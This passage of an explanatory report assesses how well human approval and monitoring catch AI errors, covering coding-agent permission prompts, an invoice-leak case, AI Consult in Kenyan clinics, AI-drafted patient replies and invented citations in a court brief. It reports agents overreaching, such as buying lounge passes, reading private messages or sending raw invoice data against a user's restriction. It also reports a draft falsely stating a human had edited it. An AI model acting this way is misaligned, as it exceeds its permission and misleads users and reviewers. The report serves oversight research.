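| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything was worse at every capacity. But these results come from modelling, with no human reviewers, and follow largely from the assumed equation. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly over 125 requests, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss 52% of them, whatever the actions were. Turan acknowledges this and credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which also simulates its human performance curves.

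The recommendation changes when fatigue is left out. Turan also assigned a penalty to each decision: 1 for asking about a safe action, 5 for running one that needed approval, and 50 for running one that should have been blocked. These penalties don't account for reviewers' mistakes. The policy with the lowest penalty was to ask about almost everything, because the program could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly all the safe ones too.

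The test set also differs from ordinary work because two-thirds of its actions count as dangerous, and that share depends on who labels them. When a language model labelled the actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, it called 87 safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one. Agreement among the three sets of labels was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

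The least realistic assumption is probably that the reviewer starts out perfect. Even Turan's most exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, more than Anthropic's testers caught after answering only a few prompts.

### Selective requests with a weaker reviewer

An example with lower catch rates shows when selective asking helps. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 4 of them dangerous and spread evenly, so that one falls in each group of 50. The reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic found. If the agent asks about all 200 actions, the reviewer catches on average:

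1 × 0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32 dangerous actions

Now suppose a filter forwards only 20 actions, including 3 of the dangerous ones, and lets the rest run. All 20 requests reach the reviewer before the drop, so the average is:

3 × 0.17 = 0.51 dangerous actions

With the filter, the reviewer answers a tenth as many requests and catches about 60% more dangerous actions. This advantage depends on how many of the 4 dangerous actions the filter forwards. If it forwards only 2, the reviewer catches an average of 0.34, barely more than the 0.32 caught by reviewing everything. If it forwards 1, the reviewer catches 0.17, about half as many as without the filter. The filter has to forward about 47% of the dangerous actions to break even (0.32 / 0.17 = 1.88 out of 4).

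Whether the filter helps also depends on how much the reviewer tires. A reviewer who caught 17% of dangerous actions throughout would catch an average of 0.68 by reviewing all 200 actions, but only 0.51 with the filter, which forwards 3 of the 4 dangerous ones. The filter is better only if the reviewer's later catch rate is below about 11%.

Neither arrangement protects the user much, since about 3.5 of the 4 dangerous actions run even with the better one. The filter found 3 of them, and the reviewer then approved about 2.5 of those. Automatically blocking all 20 forwarded actions would have stopped those 3, along with 17 safe ones. The reviewer therefore helps mainly by letting the safe actions run, but also lets most of the dangerous ones run.

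Claude Code's auto mode avoids some of this because it blocks first, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The example may underestimate the benefit of selective asking. Of the forwarded actions, 15% are dangerous, compared with 2% of all actions, and reviewers may check more carefully when they see dangerous actions more often. An experiment by Yan provides some evidence on this, though it mainly concerns rules.

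### Rules written in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in software, to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, were overreach, meaning the tasks did not call for them.

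Some participants approved or refused each of the 18 actions. Others saw only the 10 that a model had judged to need a person's decision, and the other 8 ran automatically. The rest first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

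| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

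The amount of required work completed did not explain the difference. Participants completed 94% of it when they approved every action and 97% with automated review, and the figure stayed high with user-written rules. After adjustment, the rules saved 13 seconds over approving every action, but this could have been due to chance. The time spent writing rules would matter less in longer use.

Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so 199 of their 245 overreach actions still came to them as prompts. They approved 67% of those actions, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action individually. If they had refused as often as that group, the rules and refusals together would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than asking about every action did.

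Part of this difference may come from who saw the prompts. People who had written "never" didn't get a prompt for that category, so those who did were more willing to approve. But for spending, only 4 of the 35 had chosen something other than "ask". Nineteen people approved the lounge pass when prompted, so even if those 4 would all have refused it, the approval rate would have been 54%. Among people asked to approve every action individually, it was 32%. Yan's data can't explain the remaining gap. Perhaps people who have just written a rule feel they have already been careful.

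The categories were also broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass, so "ask" was a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know what the assistant would propose. Rules based on an amount or a recipient could let users decide more in advance. Yan suggests software could propose such rules after repeated approvals and have the user confirm them. Confirmation matters because, as the previous section explained, repeated approvals may only reflect habit.

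Participants in the automated-review group saw eight fewer harmless prompts than the people asked to review every action, but the model referred all seven overreach actions to them, so both groups faced the same seven overreach decisions. The automated-review group blocked 54% of the overreach actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed everything, a difference that chance could explain. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so this result doesn't contradict Turan's model. But it suggests that removing harmless prompts won't necessarily make people more careful with the rest.

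The study has other limits. Participants had no money or private data at risk. Yan assigned later recruits only to the group that wrote rules, although the result was similar among the 94 participants originally assigned at random. Overreach also isn't always harmful. Of the people who approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have been glad it did.

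In real use, software would also have to work out which rule applies to each tool. Yan built a classifier for this, but the experiment did not use it. In a separate simulation, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered.

### When a permitted step completes a forbidden task

Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful action if the request leaves out what happened earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would give the auditor invoice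 data that the user said not to share.

The researchers designed an approval prompt, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that describes the consequence of the whole workflow. It first repeats the user's restriction word for word. Below that, it shows the file's history next to the exact action awaiting approval. A statement above the buttons explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement links to the recorded events that support it, but the reviewer has to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

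Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four versions of the prompt, with 20 people per version. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
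| The same facts, organised as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Approval of a short description multiplied the odds that a request was safe by 1.7, using the odds formula from the first section. With the ledger, the factor was about 3.6. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger contained the same facts as the log, and it is uncertain whether organising them differently reduced unsafe approvals. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger.

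The ledger did not help participants catch violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues think that one statement may be too short to explain how information passed through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than most people see at work. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe and people approve each kind at the same rates as in the experiment. With the short description, they would stop 45 unsafe requests and refuse 825 safe ones. With the ledger, they would stop about 76 unsafe requests and refuse about 1,400 safe ones, or about 19 more safe requests refused for each additional unsafe one stopped. They would also spend about 47 more hours reading.

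The extra reading is easier to justify when the agent asks for approval less often. At the median speeds in the experiment, 20 requests with a ledger take about 11 minutes to review, while 200 with short descriptions take about 54. A filter that reduces the number of requests can therefore give reviewers time to read a fuller explanation of each one, provided it still forwards enough of the dangerous actions.

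The ledger needs a trustworthy record of what the agent did. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls instead of relying on its own account. When the agent writes a file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the file inherits their recorded origins, written L:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

This rule is deliberately cautious. A file containing only totals would also have the raw invoice rows among its origins if the agent calculated the totals from them. The reviewer may need to open the linked event to see whether the agent copied the rows or only added them up.

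The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In 120 test runs designed to produce a violation, blocking reduced the number of runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. With blocking, each agent completed 4 fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. These tests assumed complete records. When some records were missing, the monitor detected 64% of violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%.

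### What a useful request contains

For the invoice example, a useful request might read: "Send `report.csv` to the auditor? You asked for summary totals only. The agent built this file from raw invoice rows (open the record). You cannot recall the email." Hossain and colleagues' work supports including the exact action, the user's restriction, the combined consequence and a link to the evidence. The request should also state when the monitor cannot identify a file's source.

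The warning about recall is based on what developers say they consider. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they were less likely to allow file deletion than other actions, and one interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes. The researchers recommend that tools show more clearly whether an action can be undone. They also found that 81% were more likely to grant access with a clearly limited scope, and 67% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. The user's original instruction helps people judge that fit.

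An approval request should contain one short question that only the user can answer. A shop's assistant wastes a customer's attention if it asks which order she means when she has only one. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) studied the questions that agents ask to clarify a task. In customer-service tests, limiting agents to between one and three questions per task reduced a measure of the user's effort by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of their task score. The users were simulated, though, and mandatory confirmations didn't count towards the limit, so the result doesn't show that an agent can safely ask for fewer permissions.

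The request also has to arrive early enough to be useful. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people checked agents' work and repaired mistakes, sometimes only at the end and sometimes at intermediate points that a model had chosen to minimise the expected total time. They finished 13.5% faster with the intermediate checks, and 39 of them preferred working this way. The study did not test whether people caught dangerous actions.

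| Part of the request | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3%, which could be chance |
| The user's restriction and the earlier steps | Unsafe approvals fell from 43.3% to 32.5% when both appeared together, which could also be chance |
| The consequence, with links to the evidence | Unsafe approvals fell from 32.5% to 24.2%, but the effect is uncertain |
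| One short question that only the user can answer | Simulated users only, and no permission requests |
| Plain language | Every participant in Yan's study saw it, so there is no comparison |
| Missing evidence | No test of whether people respond well to it |
| Whether the user can undo the action | None of the three 2026 experiments varied it |

Showing the exact action, the restriction and the log of earlier steps together reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. The experiment can't show how much the restriction would contribute without the log.

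A clearer display can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. They often defended wrong answers by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process.

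In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. But every consequence statement participants saw was correct. In a separate test, the monitor wrongly cleared 7 of 120 violations and was inconclusive on 6 more. The researchers propose an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements to test whether reviewers would open the linked records and notice the problems.

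## AI advice and AI-drafted messages in medical practice

In the approval experiments, a model proposed an action and a person checked it. Physicians work the same way when they review an AI-written reply before sending it to a patient. A clinic network in Kenya has tried the reverse, with a clinician making the decisions and a model looking for mistakes.

### How AI Consult checks a clinician

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool in Penda's electronic patient record that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for errors during the visit.

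The patient record has separate fields for the complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. When the clinical officer finishes one field and moves to another, the software automatically sends the model everything in the record so far, along with instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of each level of alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Clinicians with the tool received about 155,000 responses over some 20,600 visits, or roughly 7.5 model calls per visit.

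A green tick means the model found no concerns. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged. In one visit, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, describes a yellow alert for a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

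Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the advice right. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered calling the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Clinicians also began to ignore red alerts when there were too many, so Penda kept the red alert for missing vital signs but relaxed the rule for missing details of the patient's history. The green tick kept clinicians from waiting in case an alert was coming.

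### Fewer errors in the notes

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The model ran silently for the second group, so Penda could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579.

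A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 counting as a clinically meaningful error. The table shows the results for the main period, which began on March 1. Its last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures for the relative reduction and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

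| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Even so, the physicians found a treatment error in about half of the visits where the clinician had the tool.

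Some of those errors are debatable. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only modestly better than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22). Random disagreement usually makes a real effect look smaller, so AI Consult may have helped more than the table shows. But the physicians judged only what the clinician wrote down, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. A clinician who had already asked about a child's vomiting might record it only because an alert reminded her, which would improve her score without changing the child's care.

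For treatment, the error rate varied with the colour. The physicians found an error in 68% of visits where the model's last response on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so a green tick did not rule out an error. For tests, the error rate hardly varied with colour, at 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green.

OpenAI paid for this study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked there. The raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, which protects against the most obvious bias, but an independent group would have been better placed to choose how to measure success. The researchers also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the notes, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (21.5% and 19.1%) than the physicians' ratings did. The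 physicians' figure is safer to rely on, because clinicians had revised their notes in response to an OpenAI model, and other models from the same company might well rate the revised notes too favourably.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. Penda called them eight days after the visit and reached about 39%. Of those treated by clinicians with AI Consult, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' reactions are an imperfect measure of good care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

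Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of which involved deaths. One concerned a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician did not have the tool. The model's output was hidden from the clinician, but it included several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. The model's red alerts recommended oxygen, but alerts did not always appear in the first weeks, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw these. The reviewers found no case of the model's advice causing harm. In three cases the model failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one in which a clinician prescribed an unsuitable medicine in the first three months of pregnancy.

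### What changed after the first month

Clinicians received training when AI Consult arrived, but at first Penda did little to follow it up. In February, diagnostic errors were 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower with AI Consult, but both differences were compatible with no effect. The share of visits that ended with at least one red alert unresolved was 35–40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, so many clinicians were evidently missing or ignoring them.

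In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Experienced colleagues at each clinic showed others how to use the tool and coached them weekly. Managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Each clinician also received her rate of unresolved red alerts and her rank among colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

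Clinicians also made fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which the model's first response on any topic was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. This suggests that clinicians were learning from the alerts. They could also have been learning to write notes that the model would flag less often, though the physicians' ratings improved as well.

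The before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coaching, because during February Penda also sped up the software, adjusted the alerts and fixed problems with their display. The improvement itself is somewhat uncertain. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that a change in treatment errors this large would occur about 7% of the time if the tool's true effect had been the same in both periods. The fall in unresolved alerts is stronger evidence that clinicians' behaviour changed, but it can't show which of Penda's measures was responsible.

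Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts also gives them a reason to follow alerts they disagree with. One clinician complained that the tool flagged her injections in red even when she had documented that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A manager would need to review some of the resolved alerts to know whether clinicians had corrected a mistake or followed the alert against their own judgment.

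The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult's checks and 13.0 minutes without them, and the difference was largest in visits with many model calls.

### The randomised trial

A larger trial of the effect on patients' health followed almost immediately. Between April and July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They reported the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

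The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

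The raw rates and the adjusted result point in opposite directions, perhaps because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. If patients there were more likely to have a treatment failure whoever saw them, the raw comparison would make AI Consult look worse than it was. WEMU reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which matches the decrease in the adjusted odds, not a decrease in the number of patients with treatment failures.

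The trial was too small to show whether the advice reduced treatment failure. Its designers had planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

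Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when the clinician had AI Consult. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the better treatment plans may have been the model's own text. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, with 315 feverish patients in the antibiotic comparison, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

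Control-group clinicians may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial. The trial began four days after Korom and colleagues' study ended, in the same network, where about half the clinicians had just used the tool for eleven weeks. If some of them joined the control group and remembered what they had learned from the alerts, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 716 cases. At most 195 of those could be cases where clinicians followed the advice fully, so the panel thought they were wrong to hold back in at least 521.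 The clinicians too often rejected good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

The trial offered no incentives for following alerts, so it shows how people use the tool without the earlier study's coaching and rankings. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about four cents per patient. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to AI Consult, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial could not rule out rare harms.

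### Physicians who check AI drafts

Many physicians now receive more patient messages than they can comfortably answer. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that primary care physicians are turning to AI to draft replies. The physician reads the patient's message and the draft, edits the draft if necessary, and sends it under her own name. She is the human checkpoint, so any mistake she misses reaches the patient.

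Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians catch errors in AI-drafted messages in a 2025 simulation, reported in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained an error. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the errors were factual mistakes or harmful omissions, and physicians missed two-thirds of them on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians.

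Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine out of 20, sent each faulty draft without any edits, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Since 13 to 15 failed to deal with each error properly, another four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in it. An edited reply is therefore poor evidence that the physician checked the facts, because the physician may only have shortened the greeting or softened the tone.

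Before review, 22% of the drafts contained an error. If physicians corrected a third of those drafts and introduced no new errors, about 15% of the replies would still have been wrong. By the odds formula in the first section, a physician's approval raises the odds that a draft is right by a factor of at most 1.5. The testers who answered Claude Code's prompts did worse, but the physicians had years of training in the subject they were checking.

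The physicians did not seem to notice how much they had missed. Eighty percent said the drafts reduced their mental workload, and 75% considered them safe to use. Both opinions are understandable, since most of the drafts were fine and people are unaware of the errors they overlook.

The experiment rests on 80 decisions, from 20 physicians and four errors, and a different choice of errors could have produced a quite different catch rate. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting for a reply. But they may also have been more alert, because errors made up a large share of the drafts, while a physician at work might see dozens of good drafts before a bad one. The result is a good reason to distrust the phrase "reviewed by a physician", but it does not reliably estimate how many errors reach patients.

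### Drafted replies in real use

Studies of clinics that use these drafts mostly measure how often clinicians accept them and how much time the drafts save. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff had unneeded text on their screens.

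Other clinics had similar experiences. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that, in real use, clinicians accepted few drafts and almost always had to edit those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work.

Low use may protect patients if clinicians discard the bad drafts, but the usage figures can't show whether they do. A physician may reject a draft because it is too long or accept one because it reads well, regardless of whether it is correct. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a 2024 study, includes an example in which a patient wrote about knee and elbow pain. The model produced a 103-word draft that mentioned a possible X-ray or referral, and the physician sent a 59-word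 reply instead. The draft ended by stating that a person had "reviewed and edited" it, although nobody had done so yet. If a physician sent such a draft unchanged, the patient could be falsely told that someone had edited it.

A pleasant tone can make a weak answer look better than it is. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which 49 health professionals compared ten replies from GPT-3.5 with ten from physicians. They rated the model's replies higher for empathy and readability but found no significant difference in accuracy. Readers can judge empathy and readability from the reply itself, but they often can't judge accuracy that way, because a sentence such as "your last blood test was normal" reads the same whether or not it is true.

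AI drafts save too little time to allow much checking. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per message, which implies that a reply normally took nearly five minutes. A physician who takes an extra 20 seconds to look up the blood test loses the whole saving. Clinics that introduce drafts to save time may therefore be encouraging the quick approval that Biro and colleagues observed.

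Physicians may spend more time correcting AI-drafted replies than they would need to write their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The researchers built a tool to compare AI-generated replies with real ones from clinicians, and analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a large rural health system. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". The study is better evidence about the quality of drafts than about how many mistakes physicians catch, but it points to a problem with relying on review. If thorough correction takes longer than writing, a busy physician will either ignore the drafts or review them less thoroughly.

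### Why the two arrangements might differ

AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, while the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught about a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages. These figures don't show that a model is a better checker than a physician. The comparison is unfair to AI Consult, because the errors at Penda were often matters of judgement and clinicians could reject the model's advice. But it does show that a low catch rate has different consequences when a model checks a clinician than when a physician checks a model's drafts.

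When a clinical officer ignores a correct alert, her patient gets the same care he would have received without the tool, so a check that works only some of the time can still improve care. But when a physician overlooks an error in a draft, the model's mistake reaches the patient. AI Consult can also introduce mistakes if a clinician follows bad advice, though the trial's panel considered only about 4% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate. To know whether drafts make replies less accurate overall, a clinic would have to compare replies based on drafts with replies that physicians write without help, which also contain errors.

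The physicians may have missed some errors because they saw the draft before forming their own answer. A clinical officer writes down her diagnosis before the model comments on it, so she has her own opinion to compare with the alert. A physician who sees the draft first may never work out what she would have written. But Penda's clinicians disregarded many good red alerts, which suggests that committing to an answer first can also make people stubborn. If the order matters, answering first probably makes people better at resisting wrong advice and worse at accepting right advice. None of these studies varied the order. A simple test would give physicians the same messages and faulty drafts, but have half of them note the main points of their answer before seeing the draft.

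The tools also differ in how they interrupt clinicians. AI Consult interrupts only when it finds something serious, and its red pop-up shows the clinician where to look. A drafting tool requires the same attention for every message and doesn't mark which sentence might be wrong. Penda's experience partly supports this explanation. Clinicians ignored alerts when there were too many, and when they had to press a button to get advice, they often didn't. But Penda changed the alerts along with other parts of the software, and Korom and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison of alert levels. Red alerts were not especially rare either, since at least 35% of visits produced one even at the end of the study. Fatigue is also unlikely to explain the simulation's results, because each physician answered only 18 messages.

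The third possible explanation is access to independent evidence. Njeri could check the yellow alert about the baby's heart with her stethoscope, which gave her evidence the model didn't have. A physician reviewing a drafted reply can see the patient's message, but she may have to search the patient's record to discover that the draft gives the wrong dose or leaves out an allergy. If she doesn't search it, she can judge only whether the reply sounds reasonable.

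The Kenyan studies didn't vary how much evidence clinicians had, but some of the safety reports describe cases where the model lacked evidence. In three of the 12 reports, either the clinician had recorded too little for AI Consult to have helped, or the patient had left before care was complete. The model checks the clinician's note, so it can't detect a symptom that the clinician never asked about.

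Human review may work better for AI-written visit notes than for AI-drafted replies to messages, because the clinician has usually just seen the patient. A physician who has just examined a swollen left knee, for example, is likely to notice if the draft says it was the right. Agweyu and colleagues cite a pilot trial in Japan in which clinicians working with model-generated notes produced better documentation than those who wrote their own, without losing accuracy or efficiency. However, it was only a pilot, and it did not compare notes with messages.

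## Who answered for AI errors in a court brief, a consultancy report and an airline chatbot

The medical studies counted the errors that people missed, but did not follow what happened afterwards. In three disputes from 2024 and 2025, the business that supplied the faulty text paid for the AI error, and no model developer did. Lawyers in California cited invented cases to a court, Deloitte gave an Australian government department a report with false references, and Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer the wrong refund rule.

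### The outline in Lacey v. State Farm

Jackie Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm, and they disagreed about which of the company's internal documents she could see. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, a person who handles part of a case for the judge. On April 7, 2025, he asked for extra briefs on the documents. A week later, Lacey's lawyers filed a ten-page brief with 27 legal citations, about nine of which were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases did not exist, and several quotations attributed to real cases were false.

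The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published Wilner's sanctions order with the lawyers' sworn statements, which trace the text from person to person:

1. Trent Copeland, a partner at the law firm Ellis George, was busy preparing for a trial. He did some research with Google's Gemini and with CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, two products for lawyers, and emailed an outline to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates. He didn't mention the AI tools.
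2. A K&L Gates associate drafted the brief. He checked the cases he had found himself, but assumed that someone had already checked the ones in the outline.
3. A K&L Gates partner made general comments on the draft. He presumed that a citation check would take place before filing.
4. Copeland approved the revisions, and his firm filed the brief with his signature. He also assumed that someone had checked the citations.

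A small check would probably have revealed the problem. Nine of the 27 citations were faulty, so a random sample of five would have included at least one of them about 89% of the time.

K&L Gates had an AI policy that blocked its lawyers' access to tools such as CoCounsel until they had completed training, and neither the associate nor the partner had access. But the policy could not keep lawyers from receiving AI-generated research by email from a trusted colleague. The associate had previously worked at Ellis George and relied on its standards.

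Wilner found the brief persuasive enough to look up some of its cases. He couldn't find one of them, *Booth v. Allstate*, or a long quotation that the brief attributed to another case. He emailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m. on the day of filing, and two hours later they filed a new version without either. The sentence about the attitude of California courts, which had cited *Booth*, now cited a case from Arizona. The associate wrote that the lawyers had "inadvertently included" the original references. The new version still contained about half a dozen errors. The lawyers disclosed the use of AI only after Wilner ordered a sworn explanation and a check of every citation. The check uncovered a second invented case.

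Nobody established which tool had produced the errors. Copeland was not sure whether one of the tools had returned false information or he had made a mistake in copying.

### The signer's duty

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies that existing law supports its arguments, to the best of her knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The certification covers the whole document, whoever or whatever wrote it, so judges don't have to work out who wrote each sentence. A signer who didn't know that a colleague had used AI still had to make a reasonable inquiry.

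Wilner also relied on a court's inherent power to punish misconduct, which requires bad faith or conduct "tantamount to bad faith". Recklessness can qualify when combined with something more, such as an improper purpose. He found that the undisclosed use of AI, the missing citation check and the second faulty filing were together reckless, and that the improper purpose was to influence his decision. The improper purpose is debatable, because every brief tries to influence a decision and he did not find that anyone had set out to deceive him. His criticism of the second filing is stronger, because the lawyers had already received a warning.

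The false citations mostly described the law correctly, but Wilner did not accept this as an excuse. He had nearly repeated them in a judicial order.

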